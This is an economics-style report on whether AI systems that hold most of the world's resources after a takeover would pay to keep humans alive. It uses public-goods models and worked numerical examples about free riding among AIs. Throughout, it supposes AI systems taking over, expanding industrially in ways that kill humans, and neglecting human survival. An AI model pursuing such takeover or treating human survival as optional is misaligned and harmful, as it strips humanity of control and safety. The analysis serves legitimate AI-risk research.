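# Privileged groups and whether the most powerful AI's concern settles humanity's fate

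## Why human survival could be a public good among AI systems

A public good benefits everyone who values it, whoever paid for it, and one party can enjoy it without using it up for the rest. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Economists have asked since the nineteenth century who pays for such goods when nobody has to. The same question would arise about human survival if several AI systems held most of the world's resources and some of them cared a little whether humans live well.

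Suppose three AI systems hold nearly all resources, with 60 units belonging to A, 30 to B and 10 to C. Humans survive only if at least one system sets aside land, energy and protection for them, and no law or contract obliges any of the three to do so. Each cares slightly about human survival. If the other two spent nothing, A would spend 1% of its resources on humans, B 4% and C 5%. But the other two might well spend something, and then a system that held back would still get the human survival it wants without contributing. Which systems would contribute, and would humans fare any differently if A cared twice as much, or not at all?

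An actor's *power* is the resources it can direct to whatever it wants, such as a household's income after tax. Its *concern* is the share of those resources it would spend on human welfare if no one else spent anything. Similarly, a household that would put 2% of its income into a playground for the street if no neighbour contributed has a concern of 2% for the playground. Because concern is defined by spending, the term applies to an AI whether or not the AI has feelings. An actor with more concern may still spend less if it has less power. A household with £100,000 and a concern of 1% would spend £1,000 on the playground, while one with £20,000 and a concern of 3% would spend £600.

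### The case for treating it as a public good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the two properties that economists usually require of a public good. It must be non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's enjoyment of it leaves no less for another, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it.

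Human survival has both properties for AIs that care about the outcome. Suppose B shelters the humans. A, which also wants humans to live well, now has what it wanted, and A's having it takes nothing away from B. Nor can B shut A out, since there is no way to keep humans alive for B's purposes and dead for A's. (Food and land are of course rivalrous among the humans who use them. What the AIs share is the fact that humans are living well.)

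Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made the same argument about poverty. He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, but "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but unwilling to give as much without that assurance. Friedman used this to justify relieving poverty through taxes.

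Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a far future. It uses Paul Christiano's term "moral public goods" for goods of this kind, which people value for existing, without benefiting personally. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much per unit as the shared good, so everyone acting alone builds simulations. If all million switched together, each would give up one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of the shared good and end up a thousand times better off by their own standards. The obstacle is that each would do better still by using their own galaxy for simulations while the other 999,999 switched.

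However, human survival is a public good among AI systems only if they care about the outcome itself. An AI with a firm rule against killing humans itself, but no preference about what other AIs do to them, gains nothing when B shelters humans and would contribute nothing towards it. The AIs also have to want roughly the same outcome. If A wants billions of free people and B wants a small, well-kept reserve, B's contribution gives A only a little of what it values.

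Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes two ways of contributing to a public good: giving up resources, as volunteers do for their country's defence, and holding back from harm, as factories do when they limit pollution. Human survival needs both. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the industrial expansion that follows a takeover would kill humans by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or by taking the Earth apart for material. C could easily feed everyone and still be unable to stop A from boiling the oceans. Provision, the total resources devoted to the public good, therefore has to cover protection as well as upkeep, and protection against a stronger AI might take vastly more resources than food. The most powerful AI can therefore affect whether humans survive even if it never contributes any resources.

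### Why each may leave the cost to another

Free riding is benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. A flatmate who enjoys a clean kitchen but never cleans it is free riding. Cullity names three circumstances that encourage it: what each member of a group gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

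The encyclopedia's example of Bob and Sally shows how this can leave everyone without the good. They want a radio station that costs 150, and each would pay up to 100 to have it. If Sally contributes, Bob gains 25 by splitting the bill and 100 by paying nothing. If she doesn't, he loses 50 by paying for the station alone and gets zero by paying nothing. Either way he does better by paying nothing, and the same is true for Sally.

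The result, in which neither pays, is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor can do better by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the right is another example, since a driver who alone switched to the left would gain nothing and risk a collision. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, as it is for Bob and Sally.

Cullity distinguishes the case where some members contribute and others free ride from the case where the good is never produced. The difference matters a great deal to humans. If B supports the humans and A does not, A is free riding, and humans may live somewhat worse than they would if both contributed. If each of the three waits for the others and none contributes, nobody is free riding, because there is no good to benefit from, and humans do not survive.

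The second outcome is less likely when there are few contributors. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Cullity adds that when contributors are few and the good is important, contributing can be in a member's own interest. Someone who would dodge a tax for police serving millions of people might still join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. Three AIs look more like Hume's two neighbours than his thousand. Trillions of AIs would be more like the thousand, unless a few of them held most of the power.

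### One AI or many

Most of the debate over whether a slightly kind AI would spare humanity overlooks all this because it imagines a single AI. In a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A single AI would let humans live if its concern for them outweighed the resources it would give up. Redwood Research makes the same comparison for "the AI (or AIs)", weighing the resources needed to keep humans alive against the AIs' motivation to do so. This works if the AIs act as a bloc. If they act separately, it assumes that together they will devote as many resources to keeping humans alive as one AI with the same total motivation would, and Bob and Sally are a counterexample.

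Christiano's guess makes the problem look easier, because a billionth of all resources is a hundred-millionth of what C owns, and C would give up that much alone even if its concern were far below 5%. But the figure covers only what an AI forgoes by leaving humans alone, not the resources needed to guard them against another AI that won't. Christiano also guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by something more like a month than a year, and a month's delay could be a serious disadvantage among rivals.

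Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, thinks a world of many competing AIs is more likely than one controlled by a single system. In what Millidge calls "AI monotheism", one system improves itself until it outstrips all the others and takes control, and its values determine what happens. In "AI polytheism", many systems compete in some kind of economic or military balance. Millidge argues that runaway self-improvement needs returns to intelligence that do not shrink as intelligence grows, while most returns in the real world do shrink. Rivals also tend to band together against whoever is pulling ahead. These arguments draw on ecology and general experience, not measurements of AI, and Millidge allows that the gaps in power could still become very large.

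Millidge argues that roughly equal power is one of the conditions under which cooperative values develop, because coalitions can then restrain any single member. He also points out that there is a wide gap between being more powerful than any other individual and being more powerful than everyone else combined. A, with 60 of the 100 units, may already be more powerful than all the others combined. An AI with 30 units among many smaller ones would be the largest actor but would still have to take the others into account.

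Having more AIs does not help humans unless at least some of them specifically want flourishing people to exist. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AIs that all care about slightly different strange ends are no better for humans than one. The page accepts that if developers could make one AI in ten good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe by building a great many and hoping the good ones struck a deal. But it says present methods come nowhere near one in ten, because the right kind of caring is too complicated and too narrow a target for a process that grows AIs instead of designing them.

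The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein start from the same one-in-ten figure but draw a more hopeful conclusion. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AI will probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population of AIs will. They judge a world with many AIs safer on balance, though they warn that long wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

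But a tenth of the AIs need not hold a tenth of the power, and this is where the question of who pays starts to matter. If each AI's values are an independent draw at 10%, the chance that at least one of three is good is 27%, and with ten AIs it is 65%. The chance that the *largest* one is good stays at 10% however many there are. If any caring AI will do, building more of them helps a lot. If the largest has to care, it hardly helps at all. (Independence is generous, too. AIs that come out of similar training would probably go wrong together.)

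### Three claims about whose concern counts

The claim to test is that whether a public good is provided depends mainly on how much the largest actor cares about it. The economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, where at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, gives the claim some support. The largest actor is a natural candidate for that member. It is easy to confuse this claim with the claim that provision depends on the most caring actor, whatever its size, or on the sum of everyone's care.

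According to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding, students of politics in the early twentieth century expected policy to follow from adding up all the interested groups, each weighted by how strongly it felt. Olson's work in 1965 ended that tradition. Adding up what people would pay does show whether a good is worth having. Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150, so it is worth building, but it does not get built because neither gains by buying it alone. If Bob would instead pay up to 160 and Sally only 40, the sum is still 200, but Bob now gains 10 by buying the station alone, so he buys it. The outcome therefore depends on how the care is distributed as well as on the total.

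The AIs' combined concern for human survival matters again if they can bind one another to contribute, as citizens do through taxes. Forethought argues that a group whose members each care only slightly might then fund a shared good generously. It also found that voluntary contracts are a surprisingly poor substitute for taxation, because each party still hopes the others will make the deal without it.

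The three AIs from the beginning show where the claims part.

| AI | Power | Concern | Would spend if alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| B | 30 | 4% | 1.2 |
| C | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

If A's concern doubles to 2%, the three claims predict different results. If provision depends on the largest actor's concern, it should rise substantially. If it depends on the most caring actor's concern, it should not change, since C still cares most. If it depends on the sum of the last column, it should rise by about a quarter, because the sum goes from 2.3 to 2.9. If C's concern doubles instead, provision should barely change under the first claim, rise a great deal under the second, and rise by about a fifth under the third.

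If each acted alone, B would spend twice as much as A and more than twice as much as C, even though B is neither the largest of the three nor the most caring.

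## Olson's theory of groups in which one member pays for all

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) worked out when one member of a group would rather pay for a public good alone than go without it. He was arguing against the common belief that people who share an interest will act together to further it. He pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order.

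### When one member would pay

Olson writes $T$ for the amount of the good and $C$ for its total cost, which rises with $T$. The good is worth $V_g$ to the whole group and $V_i$ to one member, $i$, whose fraction of the group's gain is $F_i = V_i/V_g$. Costs and gains are in the same units, such as money.

A member who pays for everything gains $V_i$ and gives up $C$. Paying alone therefore beats going without whenever $V_i > C$. Dividing both sides by $V_g$ gives Olson's condition:

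$$F_i > \frac{C}{V_g}$$

A member will buy a good for the whole group if their share of the benefit is larger than the good's cost as a fraction of its value to the group. When the good costs a third of what it is worth to the group, a member who gets half the benefit will buy it, but one who gets a quarter won't. The condition only has to hold for one amount of the good.

Suppose three AIs, P, Q and R, want humans to live in protected settlements. Setting up any protection takes 16 units of resources. The first settlement takes another 1 unit, the second 3, the third 5 and so on, because each occupies land that is more useful to the AIs than the last. In total, $T$ settlements take $16 + T^2$ units. Each settlement is worth 3 units to P, 10 to Q and 2 to R, meaning that each AI would give up that many units of its own resources to have it.

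Five settlements are worth 50 to Q and cost 41, so Q would pay for all five by itself. In Olson's terms, Q gets 67% of the group's gain, which is more than the 55% of that gain needed to cover the cost.

If the same total value were spread more evenly, each settlement might be worth 6 to P, 5 to Q and 4 to R. P has the most to gain, but its best option alone is to build three settlements, which would be worth 18 to it and cost 25. P would get 40% of the group's gain, but the cost would equal 56% of that gain. Q and R would do even worse alone, so nobody pays, although the three together still value each settlement at 15. With these costs, an AI has to value each settlement at more than 8 before it will pay alone.

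### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

P, Q and R form a *privileged* group when their values are 3, 10 and 2, because Q would pay for everything alone. So do the earlier A, B and C, provided that small sums buy humans some protection, since each of them would spend something if the others spent nothing. Olson held that a privileged group will presumably get the good, even with no organisation. He called this a presumption because each member might wait for another to pay, though he doubted that they would all go on making that mistake permanently. (Humans might not survive the wait.)

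In an *intermediate* group, no member would cover the whole cost alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. The AIs form such a group when their values are 6, 5 and 4. Any two of them would gain by splitting the cost of four settlements, but they have to agree to do so first. Olson thought such groups might or might not obtain the collective good.

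A *latent* group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Suppose a million equal AIs, each deciding for itself, together value a settlement at 15. Each values it at only 0.000015, so each contributes nothing. Olson argued that only *selective incentives* can get such a group to act. These are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes, such as a rule that only union members may hold a job. A million copies of one AI that pooled their resources and spent them as a bloc would instead count as a single member that values the settlement at 15, which is more than enough for it to provide the settlement alone.

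Whether a group is intermediate depends more on whether members notice each other's contributions than on how many members it has. AIs that could inspect one another's spending might therefore remain an intermediate group at sizes where people would not. Olson accepted that a group can make contributions easier to notice by publicising them, but he knew of no group that had achieved much this way beyond better information.

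### Too little of the good, and one member paying for it

Even a privileged group gets less of the good than would be best for its members. Q stops at five settlements because a sixth would cost 11 and is worth only 10 to Q. It is worth 15 to the three AIs together, so they would all be better off if someone built it and they shared the bill suitably. Olson's rule is that the payer stops where its own gain from a little more of the good equals the extra cost:

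$$F_i \frac{dV_g}{dT} = \frac{dC}{dT}$$

The group as a whole would do best by adding settlements until $dV_g/dT$, the group's total gain from a little more, equals the extra cost. That happens at seven or eight settlements, so humans get about a third fewer than the AIs' own values would justify.

Olson's remedy is to split the cost of each addition in proportion to what each member gains from it. For the sixth settlement P would pay 2.2, Q 7.3 and R 1.5, and each would get more than it paid. Under any other voluntary split, some member's share of the extra cost exceeds its share of the extra benefit, and that member stops contributing too early. Olson saw the same problem in farm tenancies, where a tenant who buys all the fertiliser but gives half the crop to the landlord will use too little fertiliser.

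Without such an agreement, Q pays for everything.

| AI | Value of each settlement | Gain from five | Pays | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Q | 10 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| R | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

P and R already have more settlements than they would have bought for themselves, so they have no reason to add any. Q cares most about the settlements and ends up with the smallest net gain. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. He thought this pattern might explain why large countries paid so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

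Q might try to make the others pay by threatening to build nothing. The threat is weak because Q still does better by building if P refuses to pay. Olson also thought such threats would carry little weight, but his reason was that the member with the largest share of the benefit suffers most when it cuts back. This leaves out the cost that the member saves. Q would lose only 9 by building nothing, while P would lose 15. P has no reason to believe Q's threat unless Q can bind itself in advance. A large member that can commit itself first to giving little may push the cost onto smaller ones.

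The burden can also fall on smaller members when the public good is restraint from doing harm. An AI with ten times the industry of another may do ten times the damage to the oceans, and the smaller AI, if it wants humans to live, must tolerate the damage or repair it.

The result that P and R give nothing is also too stark. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) accepted that the burden is less lopsided once economists allow for *income effects*, the changes in what members will pay as they become richer or poorer. After building five settlements, Q has fewer resources and is less willing to spend them. P and R have got something they value for nothing, so they are in effect richer and may be willing to pay for a little more. The member with the largest stake still tends to carry more than its share of the burden.

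### Whether larger groups do worse

The theory's most criticized claim is that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". *Group size paradox* (Pecorino, 2025) describes the claim's application to politics, where it implies that small, concentrated interests tend to beat large, diffuse ones. For AIs, it would imply that humans are safer if only a few systems care about them.

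Olson's main reason was that each member's fraction of the benefit shrinks as others join, but the group's total gain also grows. Suppose a fourth AI joins P, Q and R and also values each settlement at 3. Q's fraction falls from 67% to 56%, but the cost falls from 55% to 46% of the group's gain, so Q still builds five settlements. The size of the group cancels out of Olson's condition, which is equivalent to $V_i > C$.

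Group size matters directly if the cost of a good rises with the number who share it. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) illustrated this with computers in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. Someone who buys a terminal for general use gets a tenth of its use in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred, so the larger department is much less likely to get one. But when Oliver and Marwell bought a program licensed for the whole computer, they let everyone use it, because other people's use took nothing from theirs. Human survival is like the program, because Q needs no more resources to protect a settlement when another AI is glad that it exists.

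Olson acknowledged this exception in a footnote, where he granted that a good whose cost stayed constant might still be provided to a group of millions if one member would buy it anyway, though in an amount far below the ideal. He dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial". Human survival among AIs that care about it would be such a case, but an important one for humans.

When the cost is fixed, a larger group is also more likely to contain someone willing and able to pay it. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one computer user in a hundred was interested enough and rich enough to buy a network connection for everyone. The chance that a group of $n$ users contains at least one such user is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for a group of 100, and nearly 100% for a group of 1,000.

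A large group may even need fewer payers than a small one. In another of their examples, users chip in for a 125-dollar program and are willing to give 5 dollars on average. If everyone would give exactly 5, it takes 25 people. If a few people would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more big givers.

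This reasoning assumes that new members bring their own resources, which is reasonable for computer users but less so for AIs dividing a fixed amount of land and energy. If the number of AIs doubles and each holds half as much, each is less likely to be able to provide the good alone, so the larger group may be no more likely to get it. Oliver and Marwell agreed with Olson that isolated people whose interests and resources are all equally small will generally not act, however many there are.

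Olson's argument also left out income effects, and Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that including them can reverse the result. Without income effects, a member gives one unit less for each unit that others give, so newcomers' contributions only replace existing ones. With income effects, a member may cut back by less. Suppose each of several identical AIs would give 10 units alone and gives half a unit less for every unit the others give. One AI gives 10, two give a total of 13.3 and ten give 18.2, and the total stays below 20 however many there are. Chamberlin found that provision rises with group size for goods that newcomers can enjoy without taking anything from existing members, but falls for goods like a cartel's high price, where a newcomer's sales reduce the others' sales.

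Olson's other claim about size, that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them, holds up better. Each AI that joins the ten adds to the value of protecting humans, while the total they give barely changes. But the shortfall need not grow when the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, so a householder who skimps on one stretch cannot free-ride on the others. If any one AI could kill all humans, restraint would be a good of this kind, and one AI that did not hold back would cancel the others' restraint.

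Larger groups can also do better when groups compete, as AIs that want humans to live might compete with AIs that want the land. The economists Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups whose chance of winning equals their share of all the effort spent. They found that larger groups win more often if the burden of effort rises fast enough, for example if doubling the effort quadruples the burden. On that assumption, one AI that supplies ten units of effort bears a burden of 100, while ten AIs that supply one unit each bear a total burden of 10. The result holds even for a prize that the winners have to divide. If each winner gets the full benefit, as with human survival, any steady rise in the burden of additional effort is enough. Esteban and Ray set aside groups in which one member would bear the whole burden, so their result does not help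 determine whether Q would do so.

The critics also have some experimental support. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small groups did, although one person's contribution made almost no difference.

### The largest stake and the most power

Olson's "largest" member is the one with the largest stake, meaning the one that gains most from a given amount of the good. His example was a cut in property tax, which saves the owner of vast estates more than the owner of a cottage. The person with the largest stake in that case is also the richest, so it hardly matters whether "largest" refers to stake or wealth.

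The most powerful AI may not be the one that pays for human survival. Suppose P has 3,000 units of resources, Q 1,000 and R 500. Q still pays for all five settlements, although P is three times as powerful. If P came to value each settlement at 6 instead of 3, no sixth settlement would be built, because it costs 11. If Q came to value each at 20 instead of 10, it would build ten. The number of settlements in this example therefore depends on how much Q values them, and doubling the most powerful AI's concern for them doesn't change it.

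Power still matters because Q needs enough resources to provide the protection. With only 30 units, it could cover at most three settlements, and with 15 it could not set up any protection. The same AI has to be both willing and able to provide it, as Oliver and Marwell's one computer user in a hundred was.

Power also affects the stake. An AI with more units will usually give up more of them for the same settlement, just as the richer household would spend more on the playground despite its lower concern. Olson's condition takes stakes as given, so it does not distinguish a stake that comes from concern from one that comes from wealth. If P grew rich enough to value each settlement at more than 10, it could replace Q as the provider even if it cared no more about humans than before.

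## Which AI would pay, and why a weak one may give nothing

Olson's condition combines an actor's concern and wealth into a single stake. Distinguishing them requires a model that represents each actor's resources separately. The standard one is the voluntary-contribution model, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed in *On the private provision of public goods*.

### How the model works

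Actor $i$ has resources $w_i$. It gives $g_i$ to the public good and keeps the rest, $w_i - g_i$, for its own purposes. Provision, $G$, is the sum of everyone's gifts. Each actor wants more of $G$ and more for itself, and does not mind who pays. All of them choose at the same time, knowing what the others have and want, and each takes the others' gifts as given. (If one actor can commit itself before the rest, provision may be lower.)

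An actor can add to what others give but can't withdraw any of it. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, treats the others' gifts as extra income that the actor has to leave in the public good. If other AIs spend 5 units on protecting humans, an AI with 50 units is in the same position as an AI with 55 that must spend at least 5 on protection.

The model includes income effects. An actor with more income would spend part of the increase on the public good and keep the rest, so when others give more, it cuts its own gift by less than they add. Bergstrom and his co-authors proved that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium under this assumption, so the model predicts a single set of contributors.

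Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, describe each actor by two quantities. Its *isolation purchase* is what it would spend on the good if nobody else spent anything. Its *free-rider-inducing supply* is the amount others must provide before it stops giving altogether. Past that point, it gives nothing however much more others give, as Ley (1996) shows with diagrams in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*.

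### If private spending never loses its value

Varian begins with a simple case in which every unit an actor keeps is worth the same to it, however many it already has. Further units of the public good are worth less and less. The actor's payoff is

$$u_i(G) + w_i - g_i$$

and it wants provision to rise until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, which is where $u_i'(G) = 1$. Call that amount $\bar{g}_i$. It is the actor's isolation purchase and also its free-rider-inducing supply, because the actor simply tops up whatever others give until the total reaches $\bar{g}_i$.

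Suppose one AI wants 8 units of protection for humans, another wants 5, and they start by giving 4 each. The total is more than the second AI would have provided alone, so it gives less, and the first gives more to bring the total back to 8. This continues until the first AI provides all 8 units and the second provides none. If both wanted 8, they could divide the contributions in any proportion, but the total would still be 8.

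Power hardly affects which AI gives in this case. As long as the keener AI can supply its 8 units, the other could become a thousand times richer and still give nothing. P, Q and R were in this position because each valued a settlement at a fixed amount, regardless of its own wealth.

### If richer AIs will pay more

Most actors don't value their millionth unit of private spending as much as their first. A common way to allow for this is a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas preferences:

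$$c_i \ln G + (1 - c_i)\ln(w_i - g_i)$$

An actor with these preferences that provides the good alone spends the fraction $c_i$ of its resources $w_i$ on it. So $c_i$ is the actor's concern, and its isolation purchase is $c_i w_i$. Using Cobb–Douglas preferences also means assuming that this fraction stays the same as the actor becomes richer or poorer.

When others give a total of $G_{-i}$, Varian's formula for the actor's gift is

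$$g_i = c_i(w_i + G_{-i}) - G_{-i}$$

or zero if that is negative. The gift reaches zero when the others provide

$$G_{-i} = \frac{c_i w_i}{1 - c_i}$$

which is the free-rider-inducing supply. For each unit that others give, an AI with a concern of 1% gives 0.99 units less, so an AI that cares only slightly free rides almost completely.

Dividing by $1 - c_i$ makes little difference when concern is small. It raises the figure by about 1% if concern is 1% and by 11% if concern is 10%. Slightly caring AIs therefore rank by concern multiplied by power. An AI with half the power and twice the concern of another has almost the same figure.

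If all the AIs care equally about humans, they differ only in power. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that when everyone has the same preferences, nobody below a certain income gives, and everyone who gives keeps the same amount for themselves. Suppose an AI with 900 units and a concern of 1% gives 9 units and keeps 891. Another AI with the same concern would give only if it had more than 891 units. An AI with 800 would give nothing, even though it cares just as much about humans, because it already has less to spend on itself than the first AI has after giving.

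### Finding the contributors

When several AIs differ in both power and concern, it is harder to tell which ones would give. Bergstrom and his co-authors suggested guessing a set of contributors, working out how much they would provide, and checking whether anyone in the set would rather stop or anyone outside it would rather join. If so, the next step is to guess another set. Three AIs allow seven possible sets, and twenty allow more than a million.

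Andreoni and McGuire found a shorter way, in two steps:

1. Work out every actor's free-rider-inducing supply and rank the actors by it. The one with the highest always contributes.
2. Go down the list. For each actor, ask how many resources it and everyone above it would need in order to sustain provision at its free-rider-inducing supply. If they have less than that, the actor contributes, and the next one can be checked. If they have enough, that actor and everyone below it give nothing.

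For Cobb–Douglas preferences the second step needs one formula. Each contributor's gift satisfies $G/c_i = w_i + G - g_i$. Adding this up over $k$ contributors shows the resources they must hold between them to sustain $G$:

$$\sum w_i = G\left(\sum \frac{1}{c_i} - k + 1\right)$$

In the opening example, A has 60 units and 1% concern, B has 30 and 4%, and C has 10 and 5%. Their isolation purchases are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.5. Only B pays, because its 1.2 units are more than enough to make A and C give nothing.

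If A's concern doubles to 2%, the free-rider-inducing supplies become 1.25 for B, 1.22 for A and 0.53 for C. B's is the highest, so B contributes. A and B would need 90.6 units of resources to sustain a supply of 1.22, but they have only 90, so A contributes too. All three would need about 49 units to sustain 0.53, and they have 100, so C gives nothing. A gives 0.41 and B gives 0.81, for a total of 1.22.

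Doubling the largest actor's concern therefore raises provision by just over 1%. Doubling C's concern instead would change nothing, even though C cares most, while doubling B's would double provision. None of the three claims about whose concern counts predicts this. Provision here depends on the largest *isolation purchase*, which is B's, although B is neither the most powerful AI nor the one that cares most.

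This holds quite generally when concern is small. Provision can't reach the highest free-rider-inducing supply in the group, because at that level nobody would give. It also can't fall below the largest isolation purchase, because Andreoni and McGuire prove that adding actors to a group never lowers provision. (If provision did fall, each earlier contributor would also want to keep less for itself and so would give more, which means provision could not have fallen.) If no AI's concern is above 5%, these two limits are at most about 5% apart, so the largest isolation purchase is enough to predict total provision to within about 5%, however many AIs there are.

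### When the largest actor's concern matters

The next example applies these papers' model to numbers invented for this report. A now holds 900 of 1,000 units, and B holds 50 but cares ten times as much about humans as A does.

| AI | Power | Concern | Isolation purchase | Free-rider-inducing supply | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1% | 9 | 9.09 | 9 |
| B | 50 | 10% | 5 | 5.56 | 0 |
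| C | 50 | 2% | 1 | 1.02 | 0 |

A gives everything, even if B starts first. Suppose B gives 5 units. A wants about 9 in all, so it adds 4.05. The total is now more than B would have provided alone, so B cuts its gift to 1.36. A then raises its own to 7.66, B stops giving, and A gives all 9.

If A's concern falls to 0.1%, A would provide only 0.9 on its own, and B alone contributes 5. In between, the amount provided changes very unevenly with A's concern.

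| A's concern | A gives | B gives | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6% | 4.1 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2% | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Humans get 5 units as long as A's concern is below about 0.55%. Once it passes about 0.62%, B gives nothing and provision rises in proportion to A's concern. B's concern has no effect while A gives 9 units, and B would still give nothing if its concern rose by half, to 15%.

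Whether this settles the fate of humans depends on how much they need. If they need 7 units to survive, they live when A's concern is 1% and die when it is 0.1%, so A's concern decides the matter. If they need 4, B would pay for that anyway, and A's concern affects only how well they live. If they need 10, nobody provides enough in either case. (This assumes that the AIs value each extra unit smoothly. If they knew that 5 units would save nobody, B might give more, or nothing.)

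Saving humanity may take far less than seven units out of 1,000. Redwood Research thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. C would give a million times that on its own, so it would save humans without any help unless they also needed protection from other AIs. The largest actor's concern decides the outcome only if saving humans takes more than any other AI would give, most plausibly because protecting them takes a lot of resources.

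The AIs may also need different amounts of resources to protect humans. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) extends the model to allow for this. If B needed half the resources A does for each unit of protection, perhaps because B already runs the farms and power stations that humans rely on, B's 5 units of resources would provide as much protection as 10 of A's. That is enough to make A stop contributing, so B would provide all the protection. When the AIs differ in this way, they rank by concern times power divided by the resources each needs per unit of protection.

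A player can end up worse off by getting better at the job, though. This happens in Cornes and Hartley's two-player example when one player's cost falls from twice the other's to the same level, and its contribution rises from nothing to half of the total. An AI that wanted humans to live might therefore still prefer not to become too good at looking after them.

### Whether AIs would give in this way

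People do not give to charity in this way. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that under the model, the fraction of a group's members who give shrinks towards zero as the group grows. He thought this contradicted even the broadest facts about charity, and concluded that people must also have other motives for giving.

The AIs might each give a fixed share of their income regardless of what the others give. Forethought thinks people today divide their spending in roughly fixed shares, because they rarely move money towards a charity when they learn how much good it does per dollar. If three AIs each gave their full isolation purchase out of habit or principle, they would provide 15 units instead of 9. None would free ride, and doubling C's concern would add a unit. Even with A's concern at 0.1%, humans would get 6.9 units. Total provision would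 equal the sum of the isolation purchases, so the largest actor would matter only in proportion to its share of that sum.

AIs could also give much less than the model predicts. Forethought suspects that very rich actors will act mainly on *linear* preferences, where the billionth unit of something is worth as much as the first. An AI that valued both its own projects and human welfare linearly, but its projects more per unit, would act like the galaxy owners who build only simulations of themselves. It would prefer that humans lived well, but it would spend nothing on them, even if it were the only AI.

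The LessWrong discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* addresses this point. An AI might prefer to preserve the Earth and still give that up for the much larger resources it would gain elsewhere. A reply agrees, but counts an AI as caring enough to give up a billionth of its resources only if it would actually accept small losses when it had to choose. In the voluntary-contribution model, the linear AI has a concern of zero, whatever it says about humans.

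An AI that "cares a little" about human survival could be one that contributes a fixed share regardless of what others do, one that contributes only if nobody richer or more concerned does, or one that never contributes. The type of AI matters as much as its power, and its stated preference for human survival would not be enough to identify the type.

### An AI that gives nothing may still care

B still values protection, even though it gives nothing while A contributes. Cornes and Hartley point out that an actor can value a good and give nothing toward it. This happens when another unit is worth less to the actor than the resources needed to provide it. With provision at 9, B would give up 0.62 of a unit of its own resources for one more unit of protection, and C would give up 0.11. A would give up exactly 1, which is why it stops there. Together the three would give up 1.73 units of resources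 for another unit of protection that takes only 1 to provide, so they provide too little even by their own standards, as Olson's privileged groups do.

From the outside, B looks just like an AI that would not mind if every human died. Someone who knew that B had 50 units and saw it give nothing while A gave 9 could conclude only that B's concern was at most about 15%. If A instead gave nothing while B gave 5, A's concern could be at most 0.55%. Failing to help humans is therefore fairly good evidence that a very powerful AI cares little about them, but poor evidence that a weak one doesn't care.

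The difference between B and an indifferent AI appears if A stops contributing, for example because it loses its resources or a later version of it has different values. B would then start contributing, and provision would fall from 9 to 5. If B were indifferent, C would contribute instead and provision would fall to 1. If C were also indifferent, it would fall to zero. AIs that care too little or have too little power to contribute while A does are therefore a reserve. Suppose humans need 4 units and there is a 10% chance that A will stop caring. B's concern protects them against that risk, even though there is a 90% chance that B never contributes anything.

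The reserve is smaller than it looks, because its members free ride on each other too. With A gone, B and C provide 5 units, not 6. Adding more AIs like B barely helps. Two of them would provide 5.3 units, ten would provide 5.5, and no number of them could reach 5.56, since at that point each would stop giving. The same kind of limit kept total gifts below 20 in the earlier example of identical AIs. If humans need 7 units, a million AIs like B, with 50 million units of resources between them, could not replace A without some agreement that each will contribute a share.

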